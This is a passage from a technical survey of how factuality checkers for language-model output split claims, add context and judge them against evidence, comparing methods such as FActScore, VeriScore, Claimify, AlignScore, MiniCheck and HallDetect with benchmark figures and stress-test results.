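| Same examples, reworded instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9 |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8 |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0 |
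| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1 |

The prompts' scores differ by only 2.3 points on average, although one prompt produces more than twice as many claims as another. PredPatt scores much lower because it often produces claims that the text doesn't make. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia article is unlikely to support.

Small differences can still change a ranking. InstructGPT scored higher than Alpaca 65B, an open model, with the WiCE prompt (43.2 to 42.8) but lower with the Russell-style prompt (40.1 to 44.0).

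DecompScore, Wanner and colleagues' measure of splitting quality, is the average number of claims per passage that the original sentence supports. It uses the same verifier as FActScore, but checks the claims against the original sentence instead of Wikipedia passages. A splitter gets a high DecompScore by dividing the text finely and leaving little out, and invented claims don't raise the score.

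However, repeated claims do count, so a splitter could get a very high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same claims over and over, as Huang points out. Repetition also gives some details more weight than others. One test sentence says that the mathematician John Nash earned two degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. The FActScore prompt and the Russell-style prompt each produce nine claims from the full sentence. With the FActScore prompt, three claims name the institute as the place where he earned his degrees, and only one gives the year. With the Russell-style prompt, one names the institute and three give the year. A wrong year would therefore lower the score by one ninth with the FActScore prompt and by one third with the Russell-style prompt.

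Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This raised FActScore by 2.6 to 4.2 points for the splitters in the table. The increase was largest for the WiCE prompt, where the filter removed only 0.2 claims per biography, so the removal of invented claims can hardly explain it. The data included replies in which a model declined to write a biography. The filter probably removed every claim from many of these refusals, which took them out of the average. With the FActScore prompt, filtering raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2 to 59.9, close to the 60.4 that Min and colleagues had calculated without refusals.

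### Adding the missing context

Decontextualization rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, show that replacing pronouns is not always enough. In their example, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson includes the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Even after "she" becomes "Ann Jansson", a document about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm the claim.

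Adding every known detail is no better. If the claim includes the footballer's birth date and club, a document has to confirm those as well, and few will. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular facts", which identify their subject with as little added information as possible. Let M be the set of rewrites that make a claim unambiguous, and let E(m) be the documents that fully support a rewrite m. The best rewrite is

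$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

The preferred rewrite is the one that the most documents support. To identify a man called Jason Martin, for example, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents are likely to describe him that way.

Nobody can count all the supporting documents in practice, so the method approximates this with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo:

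1. The model identifies the main subject of the claim and decides whether it knows of others with the same name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession, birth year or location.
2. The model takes that detail from the original text and adds it to the claim.

The first prompt relies on the model's memory, so it can miss a namesake that the model has never encountered. The method also assumes that each claim contains only one ambiguous name.

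To measure the harm done by adding too much detail to a claim, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT answers with two existing types of prompt, a simple one and the more cautious one from SAFE. One rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that also called the album a compilation. They then had a language model write an article that supported the original claim but not the added detail, and tested whether the verdict changed from supported to unsupported.

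It did for 13.4 percent of all claims with the simple prompt and 3.9 percent with SAFE's. But some of the added details were necessary. After reviewing these cases by hand, Gunjal and Durrett concluded that the simple prompt had added too much to 9.6 percent of claims and SAFE's to 1.7 percent. In a biography with 35 facts, that would be about three claims with the simple prompt and fewer than one with SAFE's. The added details were left out of the articles on purpose, so these figures show how often the problem can occur but don't measure how common it is in practice.

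They also tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Rewriting method | Average words per claim | Correct, supported claims | Correct, unsupported claims | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 77.5% | 22.4% | 68.7% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 84.3% | 33.6% | 76.2% |
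| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 81.3% | 31.9% | 73.4% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 81.5% | 38.8% | 74.7% |

All three methods helped, but the checker still got more than 60 percent of the unsupported claims wrong. Molecular facts did best on those claims, and the simple prompt did best overall. About 16 percent of the claims were unsupported, so molecular facts led on them by roughly six claims.

Molecular facts have a clearer advantage in adding the right amount of detail. In a manual review of 25 claims, 52 percent of the molecular facts were unambiguous without excess detail, compared with 24 percent for SAFE's prompt and 16 percent for the simple one. SAFE's prompt left 76 percent ambiguous, and the simple prompt added too much detail to 56 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that SAFE's prompt rarely adds excess detail partly because it adds too little.

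### Which part of a longer claim to judge

Once a claim is rewritten, it may contain several facts. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a false statement that Quentin Tarantino was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting it produces three claims: he was a director, he was highly influential, and he worked in 1930s cinema. Only the last is false, but if the rewriting step adds "in the 1930s" to all three, they all fail.

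Rewriting sentences before splitting them can also make the score count the same fact several times. If the program adds "an American filmmaker" to each sentence about Tarantino, every sentence yields a claim that he is an American filmmaker.

DnDScore checks each short claim alongside a rewritten version that supplies context. GPT-4o mini splits a sentence and produces both versions in one call. The verifier then receives the source, with the rewritten claim as context, and judges whether the short claim is true. In one biography, the short claim that a Mexican wrestler had begun his wrestling career was true, but the rewritten version added another wrestler's real name and failed an ordinary check. DnDScore accepted the short claim despite the wrong name in the context.

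The paper uses the same 6,000 biographies as the earlier study, so the texts are identical in every row below.

| What the splitter produces | What the verifier judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims from the Russell-style prompt | Short claim alone | 33.0 |
| The same claims, rewritten as molecular facts | Rewritten claim | 46.0 |
| Sentences rewritten first, then split | Resulting claim | 44.6 |
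| Pairs of short and rewritten claims | Short claim alone | 35.9 |
| The same pairs | Rewritten claim | 47.7 |
| The same pairs | Short claim, with the rewritten claim as context (DnDScore) | 51.6 |

Adding context raises the score by 13 points for one set of claims and 12 for the other, far more than the differences between prompts in the earlier study. Much of this increase is probably a real improvement, because a claim like "She has appeared in several television series" can't be checked without knowing who "she" is. Nearly half of the claims that passed only after rewriting had a pronoun replaced.

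But the paper has no human labels for these verdicts, so it doesn't show that 51.6 is closer to the truth than 47.7. With DnDScore, 16.5 percent of the short claims changed from unsupported to supported, and only 0.5 percent changed the other way. Context should also expose some false claims that had passed because they were vague, and rewriting alone changed 3.3 percent of claims from supported to unsupported. One possible explanation is that the verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model, treats the context as evidence. The prompt presents it as given, although it comes from the text being checked.

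Claims also often overlap. A filter that keeps only distinct and informative claims removed almost half of the claims from sentences that had been rewritten first, and lowered their score from 44.6 to 40.9. It changed the other scores in the table by 2.5 points or less.

### Deciding what is checkable

Many texts also contain opinions, advice and statements too vague to check. Suppose an answer makes eight factual claims, six of them supported, and expresses four opinions. Its factual claims score 6/8, or 0.75. If the splitter keeps the opinions and the verifier rejects them, the score falls to 6/12, or 0.50. If the splitter drops the opinions but also misclassifies one unsupported claim as an opinion, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86.

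*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with all the details needed to identify what it refers to. VeriScore extracts only claims of this kind. For each sentence, the extraction model also receives up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence so that it can replace pronouns. The verifier then checks each claim against up to ten Google results.

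VeriScore often extracts claims that are larger than atomic facts. It counts "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. Song and colleagues argue that some statements lose their meaning if they are split further, such as the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

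The filter seems to distinguish well between types of text. It found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and only 0.03 in short stories. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments. They objected to SAFE claims such as "I am 1000% better", "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes", and noted that SAFE had split one statement about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

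That comparison favored VeriScore in two ways. The instructions were to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and VeriScore is designed to leave out such content. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and the check might have removed some of the trivial claims.

Vague claims remain a problem even with this filter. When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, they found 55 percent supported, 3 percent contradicted and 42 percent inconclusive. One inconclusive claim was that a systematic review on nicotine had appeared in a journal in 2019, but the claim didn't identify the review. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a vague claim lowers the score as much as a false one.

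The number of extracted claims affects both precision and recall in VeriScore, and the final score is their harmonic mean. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses they compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead sets K to the median number of supported claims. This K is lower for the same responses, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

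Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, separates the decisions that VeriScore makes in a single step. It first selects the verifiable content, then resolves ambiguities, then extracts claims. If a sentence has several plausible readings and the context doesn't show which is right, Claimify flags the sentence instead of guessing, so it avoids attributing to the text something it may not mean. But if a checker ignores the flagged sentences, a model could keep its errors from being counted by writing ambiguously.

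Metropolitansky and Larson evaluated splitters on whether the original text entails each claim, whether the claims cover all the verifiable content and nothing else, and whether missing context would change a verdict. The original text entailed 99 percent of Claimify's claims, which tied with one other method for the best result. Claimify also had the best coverage and was the least likely to omit context that affected the verdict.

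Opinions can be hard to recognize. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) contains 94 ChatGPT answers that people labeled at each step of the checking process. ChatGPT wrongly judged that 46 of the 277 sentences with factual content, about one in six, contained nothing to check. The data included only 16 opinions, and ChatGPT classified more of them as factual claims than as opinions. A filter this weak would cause both kinds of distortion. Current models are much stronger than ChatGPT was in 2023, so these error rates are probably out of date.

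### Direct tests of splitting quality

Factcheck-Bench also compares ChatGPT's splits with human ones. For 211 of the 277 sentences, ChatGPT and the annotators produced the same number of claims, with very similar wording (a word overlap of 0.88). ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 sentences and fewer for 18.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the annotation tool gave people an automatic split to edit. Two splits can also have similar wording but differ in an important way. One answer about Canada said that Queen Elizabeth II was "also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms". To be clear on its own, the claim has to be rewritten as either 15 realms other than Canada or 16 including it. An incorrect version may differ from a correct one by only a word or two.

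Huang's DecMetrics measures splitting quality without human splits, using an entailment model trained for the purpose. It has three parts:

- Completeness is the probability that all the claims together support the original text, so it falls when the splitter omits something.
- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports, so it falls when the splitter invents something.
- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program groups claims if one entails another and calculates

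$$-\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four unrelated claims score 1.39 (using natural logarithms). The four claims about Longwood House would score 0, because the most detailed one, that it is among the best Napoleonic museums in the world, entails the others.

All three numbers are necessary. In Huang's test, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, had by far the highest entropy (2.62), which measures variety. But the variety came from unrelated statements, and only 11 percent of its claims were correct.

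Huang then used these measures as rewards to train small splitters. The largest, with 780 million parameters, reached 93.7 percent completeness and 99.0 percent correctness, compared with 95.7 and 94.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, a model about 40 times its size. Most of this performance came from ordinary training on examples. Adding the rewards left completeness unchanged and raised entropy only from 0.25 to 0.28.

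High scores on these measures did not lead to better verdicts. Huang ran seven checkers on claims from the trained splitter and on claims from GPT-4, and all seven were more accurate with GPT-4's. The best checker's balanced accuracy was 72.4 percent with the trained splitter, 73.3 percent with GPT-4, and slightly higher still on unsplit claims.

### Splitters trained on verdicts

A more direct approach is to reward a splitter when the final verdicts are right. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. For each sentence, the model finds the checkable content, adds missing context, and notes relations such as cause, time order, attribution and negation before writing the claims. Noting these relations is meant to prevent the loss of conditions and qualifiers.

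The model was first trained on about 13,700 splits produced by a much larger model. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct formatting, verdicts that matched human labels, and passing a quality checklist applied by another model. The table gives averages over six test sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

| Splitter | Model size (parameters) | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
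|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 8 billion | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| DyDecomp | 70 billion | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8 billion | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| New prompt, no training | 8 billion | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| New prompt, no training | 405 billion | 8.7 | 71.1 |
| New prompt, with training | 8 billion | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Training made a small splitter model perform as well as one 50 times larger. But the trained splitter beats the VeriScore prompt by only two points, and more than half of that lead comes from one test set of long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. On that set, its balanced accuracy was 55.5 percent, where guessing would give 50.

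DyDecomp, an earlier system, was trained only to decide when to split a text, with the verifier's confidence as the reward. It rarely split anything, and the verifier detected only 8 percent of the unsupported Copilot answers when it used DyDecomp's claims. When Magomere and colleagues trained their own model without the quality checklist or the initial examples, it also produced fewer, larger claims, though the problem was less severe. Its macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on data similar to its training set but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on a set of general-knowledge answers.

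Three of the researchers also rated splits of 25 responses on five qualities, including clarity and completeness, without knowing which method had produced them. The FActScore prompt left out very little but scored close to zero for avoiding overlap. The trained model did well on all five qualities.

The trained splitter still depends on the verifier it was trained with. When Magomere and colleagues paired it with a different verifier, macro-F1 on the Copilot answers fell from 59.2 to 18.7. Each answer yields about 30 claims, and the new verifier rejected far too many of them.

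## How a claim is judged against evidence

Developers use three main kinds of verifier to judge a claim against evidence: general entailment models, small models trained for this task, and large language models that follow a prompt.

### Entailment over sentence pairs

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models did little better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the length of the inputs. Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles and summaries. In one example, the model assigned a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the summary, even though the article did not support the summary's third sentence.

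SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. Suppose the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks. The fans were happy." An entailment model might give these probabilities (the numbers are illustrative):

| Source sentence | "The Knicks beat the Bucks." | "The fans were happy." |
|---|---|---|
| "The Knicks beat the Rockets." | 0.02 | 0.05 |
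| "The fans were excited." | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Highest in the column | 0.02 | 0.96 |

SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the strongest support for that summary sentence, and averages these values. The summary scores 0.49. If E is the table of probabilities, with a row for each source sentence i and a column for each of the N summary sentences j, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

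In the example that had fooled the model, the highest values were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The score was 0.67, and the low third value showed which sentence was faulty.

This method has trouble with a summary sentence that combines two source sentences, such as "The Knicks beat the Rockets and the fans were excited." Each source sentence supports only half of it, so both probabilities should be low. Laban and colleagues compared summary sentences with blocks of two source sentences instead, but balanced accuracy rose only from 74.4 to 74.7 percent on their six sets of news summaries. Larger blocks also can't help when the two facts are far apart in the source.

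Keeping only the highest value also means that one mistaken high probability is enough for a false sentence to pass. A second version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 ranges and converts the counts into a score using learned weights. This version reached 74.4 percent, compared with 72.1 for the simple one and 69.4 for QuestEval.

The benefit of sentence pairs depended on the entailment model. With a model trained on a single standard dataset, comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts raised the simple version's accuracy from 56.4 to 70.3 percent. With a model trained on a second dataset as well, both approaches gave 72.1 percent, so better training data had made splitting unnecessary, at least for news articles.

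### AlignScore and the best chunk

AlignScore (2023) is a model with 355 million parameters trained to judge longer passages. Its 4.7 million training examples come from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it handles a source of any length:

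1. The program cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the generated text into sentences.
2. The model scores each sentence against each chunk.
3. The program keeps the best chunk's score for each sentence.
4. It averages these scores.

*Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) uses overlapping chunks that end at sentence boundaries, so a cut is less likely to separate a fact from its context.

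A single chunk can support a sentence that combines neighboring facts, but not one that combines facts from opposite ends of a report. Keeping only the best chunk also discards any other chunk that contradicts the claim.

The amount of surrounding text included with the evidence can change the score considerably. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, added zero, one or two neighboring sentences on each side, and kept the highest score. For the same summaries of human rights judgments, AlignScore's average was 0.36 with no neighbors, 0.52 with one and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and SummaC's hardly changed. Mujahid and colleagues describe the increases as improvements, but they had no human labels to show that the higher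 scores were more accurate. With a cutoff of 0.5, many of these summaries would probably pass or fail depending on how many neighboring sentences were included.

AlignScore also makes mistakes with names and numbers. It gave 0.97 to a claim about Napoleon's wife "Mari Louze", although the source calls her Marie Louise. For a claim that mountains reach "2,000 ft", changing the number to "2000" reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.02.

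Wang, Kulkarni and Qi traced some of AlignScore's problems to its training data. To create unsupported examples, AlignScore's developers had a model generate answers that were meant to be wrong, but many were right. The three researchers removed such errors, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a new model on about a tenth as much data. Its AUC averaged 83.1 over four benchmarks, against 79.6 for AlignScore. AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a checker scores a random supported text above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 50.

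### How MiniCheck's training data was made

*MiniCheck* goes further and builds its own training examples. They are meant to teach a small model to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. One method starts from a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For "The bridge is older than the tunnel", they could be "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The tunnel opened in 1937".
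3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this document and the claim form an unsupported example.

In a second method, GPT-4 summarizes part of a real document in one sentence. A program then deletes one source sentence at a time to see which facts in the summary are no longer supported. It also pairs each summary sentence with other parts of the document, which may support it indirectly.

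The two methods produced only 14,000 examples, and the best version of MiniCheck was trained on these plus 21,000 ordinary entailment examples. The next table shows results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten sets of human-labeled claims, most of them written by language models. The cost shown is for checking all 13,000 test claims.

| Verifier | Type | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
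| SummaC, learned weights | Entailment over sentence pairs | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, highest value | Entailment over sentence pairs | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | Trained checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Trained checker | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted language model | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompted language model | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 75.3% | $107 |

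The synthetic examples seem to account for much of MiniCheck's accuracy. The same base model trained on 163,000 ordinary entailment examples reached only 61.4 percent, and training AlignScore further on the 14,000 synthetic examples raised its accuracy from 70.4 to 72.7 percent. The learned version of SummaC did worse here than the simple one, although it had done better on news summaries.

Scores vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. MiniCheck scored 86.2 percent on one dataset and 59.0 percent on another, which contains answers to experts' questions. No verifier scored above 60 percent on that second dataset.

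A prompted language model needs no special training. The prompt contains the document, the claim, and an instruction to judge whether the document supports the claim or to give a score. The model can also explain its verdict, which MiniCheck cannot do. The language models in the table date from 2023 and early 2024, so MiniCheck's near-tie with GPT-4 is weak evidence of how it compares with current models.

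### Stress tests

High agreement with human labels does not prove that a verifier compares the claim's meaning with the source. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for other explanations for this agreement. They tested QuestEval, the learned version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality) and GPT-4o-mini prompted to rate consistency.

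Researchers trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as shared word pairs, shared names and the relative length of source and summary. Summaries that it labeled correctly with high confidence counted as easy, and those it labeled wrongly with high confidence counted as hard. All six metrics tested did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC declined most sharply, while the other four declined less on summaries of medium difficulty.

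This suggests that the metrics rely partly on surface features, but the test probably exaggerates the effect. In the hard group, surface features point to the wrong answer, so even slight reliance on them lowers a metric's performance. Summaries that people mislabeled are also likely to fall into this group, because the classifier may be right when the label is wrong.

**Corrections and harmless edits.** Ramprasad and Wallace next used pairs of summaries, one with a factual error and one in which a person had corrected it with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries in ways that should not affect consistency, such as paraphrasing or reordering sentences. A good metric should score the corrected summaries higher than the faulty ones, and the rewritten summaries about the same as the faulty ones.

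QuestEval and SummaC did not give the corrected summaries meaningfully higher scores. All the metrics except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini gave much higher scores when the rewrite added an irrelevant sentence from the source, and the gain was often at least as large as that from a real correction. Part of this gain comes from averaging. If one of three sentences is wrong, the mean is 0.67, and adding a supported sentence raises it to 0.75.

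MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a rewrite expressed the same meaning with a negation. In one case, the original said a student was mistaken about the date of a test, and the rewrite said the student did not realize the test was not on that day. GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable at distinguishing corrections from harmless edits. The researchers only spot-checked the rewrites, so a few may contain real errors.

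**Empty phrases.** They also chose the phrase "the document discusses", based on word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and a second phrase stating that the summary entails the information in the document. Neither phrase contains information about the subject, but SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored the phrases alone over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding one to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting an error. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and summaries by much smaller models. The scores given by GPT-4o-mini barely changed.

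The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the effect:

| Metric | Original claim | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last figure is almost exactly the average of the first two. The phrase probably only raised the average without changing the verdict on the original claim, so judging each claim separately would prevent the problem. For SummaC and AlignScore, the last figure is well above that average, so averaging cannot be the only cause.

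Mujahid and colleagues repeated the test of harmless edits on long documents with a newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Its scores changed very little, except for negations, especially in legal texts. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the legal summaries. Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests on models from 2026.

### When the verifier's knowledge conflicts with the source

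GPT-4o-mini did best in these tests, but it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace measured this using Wikipedia articles and versions altered to support a false claim. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2 percent of cases with the original articles and 3.1 percent with the altered ones, where the unsupported claim was true in the real world. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with the altered articles.

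It still ranked about 97 percent of the pairs correctly. But the pairs were clear-cut, and a checker usually has to accept or reject a single claim without seeing an alternative. The errors that Peisakhovsky and colleagues studied were true details that the source doesn't mention. These are probably harder to recognize than claims that the source openly contradicts.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found a much larger effect in a related task. They asked 13 language models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The models should have accepted answers that matched the new reference, but they often rejected them. On science questions with a random replacement of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, which is no better than guessing. With plausible replacements, it fell from 99.1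 to 77.1 percent.

When the replacement matched the model's own answer, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the models could do the task but relied too much on their own knowledge. Larger models were not consistently better, but reasoning before answering helped a lot. With random replacements, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 49.3 percent, while its reasoning version's fell only from 99.0 to 85.2. GPT-5's fell from 97.6 to 95.3. A short reference answer contains much less information than a full article, so these figures do not directly measure how well the models would check a summary.

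A study of more recent judges found little sign of the problem. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used Kimi and DeepSeek to grade texts generated from 912 true inputs and from fictional and counterfactual versions of them. On a scale of 1 to 5, Kimi's average faithfulness rating was only 0.049 points lower for the counterfactual versions than for the true ones, and DeepSeek's was 0.177 points lower. Neither judge penalized sentences it believed to be counterfactual more than human annotators did.

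### When the search finds the wrong evidence or none

*MiniCheck* labels a claim "unsupported" whether the evidence contradicts it or does not mention it. The label also covers claims for which the search returned nothing useful.

As the Ann Jansson example showed, a page about another person with the same name can appear to confirm a false claim. It can also lead the verifier to reject a true claim, such as one that correctly names the footballer's club. The table shows the verdicts a perfect verifier would return if it assumed the page it received was about the right person.

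| What the search returns | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| The right page, which covers the point | Supported | Unsupported |
| The right page, which does not mention it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Nothing | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A page about a namesake | Usually unsupported | Supported if true of the namesake |

When a search fails to find the relevant evidence, the checker usually rejects true claims as well as false ones. Developers who measure only how many errors the checker catches will therefore miss most failed searches, which appear as false alarms. Retrieving more documents reduces these false alarms but makes it more likely that one of the documents is about a different subject with the same name. A separate "not found" label would at least show users which claims need another search.

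### Checking without a source

Some methods avoid search by comparing a model's answer with other answers from the same model. SelfCheckGPT (2023) gives the model the same prompt several times, with some randomness, and compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. The answers should agree on a fact the model has learned and will probably differ otherwise. One version uses a language model to judge whether each new answer supports the sentence.

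*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares smaller units. It turns each answer into facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, then checks how consistently each fact appears across the answers. It detects errors about as well as leading sentence-level methods but is more useful for correcting them. Corrections based on its results increased factual content by 35.5 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for those based on SelfCheckGPT.

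*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses fewer model calls by checking specific details instead of generating whole new answers. If an answer says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, the program prompts the model for the years Argentina won. A reply of 1978, 1986 and 2022 reveals that 2006 is wrong. The program also flags a detail if the model's probabilities indicate low confidence in its reply. On machine-written biographies, however, the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT was more accurate.

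All these methods treat agreement as evidence of truth, so they miss errors that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its main reply and in 15 random samples. They measured variety among the sampled answers with semantic entropy, which DecMetrics applies to claims. Its AUC for detecting errors was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent, which is about the same as guessing or worse.

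If all the sampled answers have the same meaning, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. Correct answers often vary a little, so a repeated error can appear more reliable than a correct answer. Taking more samples does not help if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Different models seldom shared the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Using a second model as a verifier should therefore expose many of these errors, and Tan and colleagues improved detection by training a small classifier on a second model's internal activity. But two models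 can learn the same misconception, and neither method establishes whether a source supports the claim.

### HallDetect, a small verifier from 2026

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, return to entailment models but also look for contradictions. Their system, HallDetect, runs on one consumer graphics card:

1. A compressed language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters lists the claims in a text, keeping the original wording.
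2. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks of different sizes.
3. An entailment model with 435 million parameters compares each claim with every chunk. The claim's score is the highest probability of entailment minus the highest probability of contradiction, which may come from different chunks.
4. If any claim scores 0 or less, the program flags the text. Otherwise, it calculates the geometric mean of the n claim scores and subtracts it from 1:

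$$\text{hallucination score} = 1 - \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \text{score}(c_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

The program flags the text if one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores is above 0.5. Three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.57, so one weak claim is enough to flag the text. With an ordinary mean, the result would be 0.37 and the text would pass.

Claims that the source doesn't mention are hard to score with this formula. Both probabilities are close to 0, so a tiny difference between them decides whether the score is just above or just below 0. The program always flags the text if the score is just below 0, but a long text can still pass if it is just above. For example, a text with nine claims at 0.9 and one at 0.01 has a hallucination score of only 0.43.

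Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect with three language models for listing the claims, and the ranges in the table cover all three. The last column shows the F1 of the same entailment model when it compares the whole source with the whole text.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, entailment model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries from the QAGS study | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64 |
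| Dialogue summaries | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.29 |
| Summaries with planted errors | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.47 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.43 |

HallDetect misses few faulty texts, but it raises many false alarms. Almost four out of five of the dialogue summaries it flagged were consistent. On the news summaries, comparing whole texts misses about half of the faulty ones (recall 0.52), but most of the texts it flags are faulty (precision 0.83). HallDetect both splits the text into claims and divides the source into chunks, so the experiment does not show which of these made the difference.

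On the news summaries, HallDetect's F1 was only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than that of a simplified SelfCheckGPT, which also flagged nearly every faulty summary. Prompting the same compressed language models to judge the summaries directly gave much lower F1 scores, between 0.32 and 0.59. Those models date from 2024, so stronger ones might do better. Oukelmoun and colleagues have not yet compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, the most similar existing checker.

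## Whether splitting a claim improves the verdict

Splitting a claim shows which part failed the check, but it doesn't necessarily make the overall verdict more accurate. Researchers who have compared verdicts with and without splitting report that it improves accuracy in some settings and reduces it in others.

### Arguments on both sides

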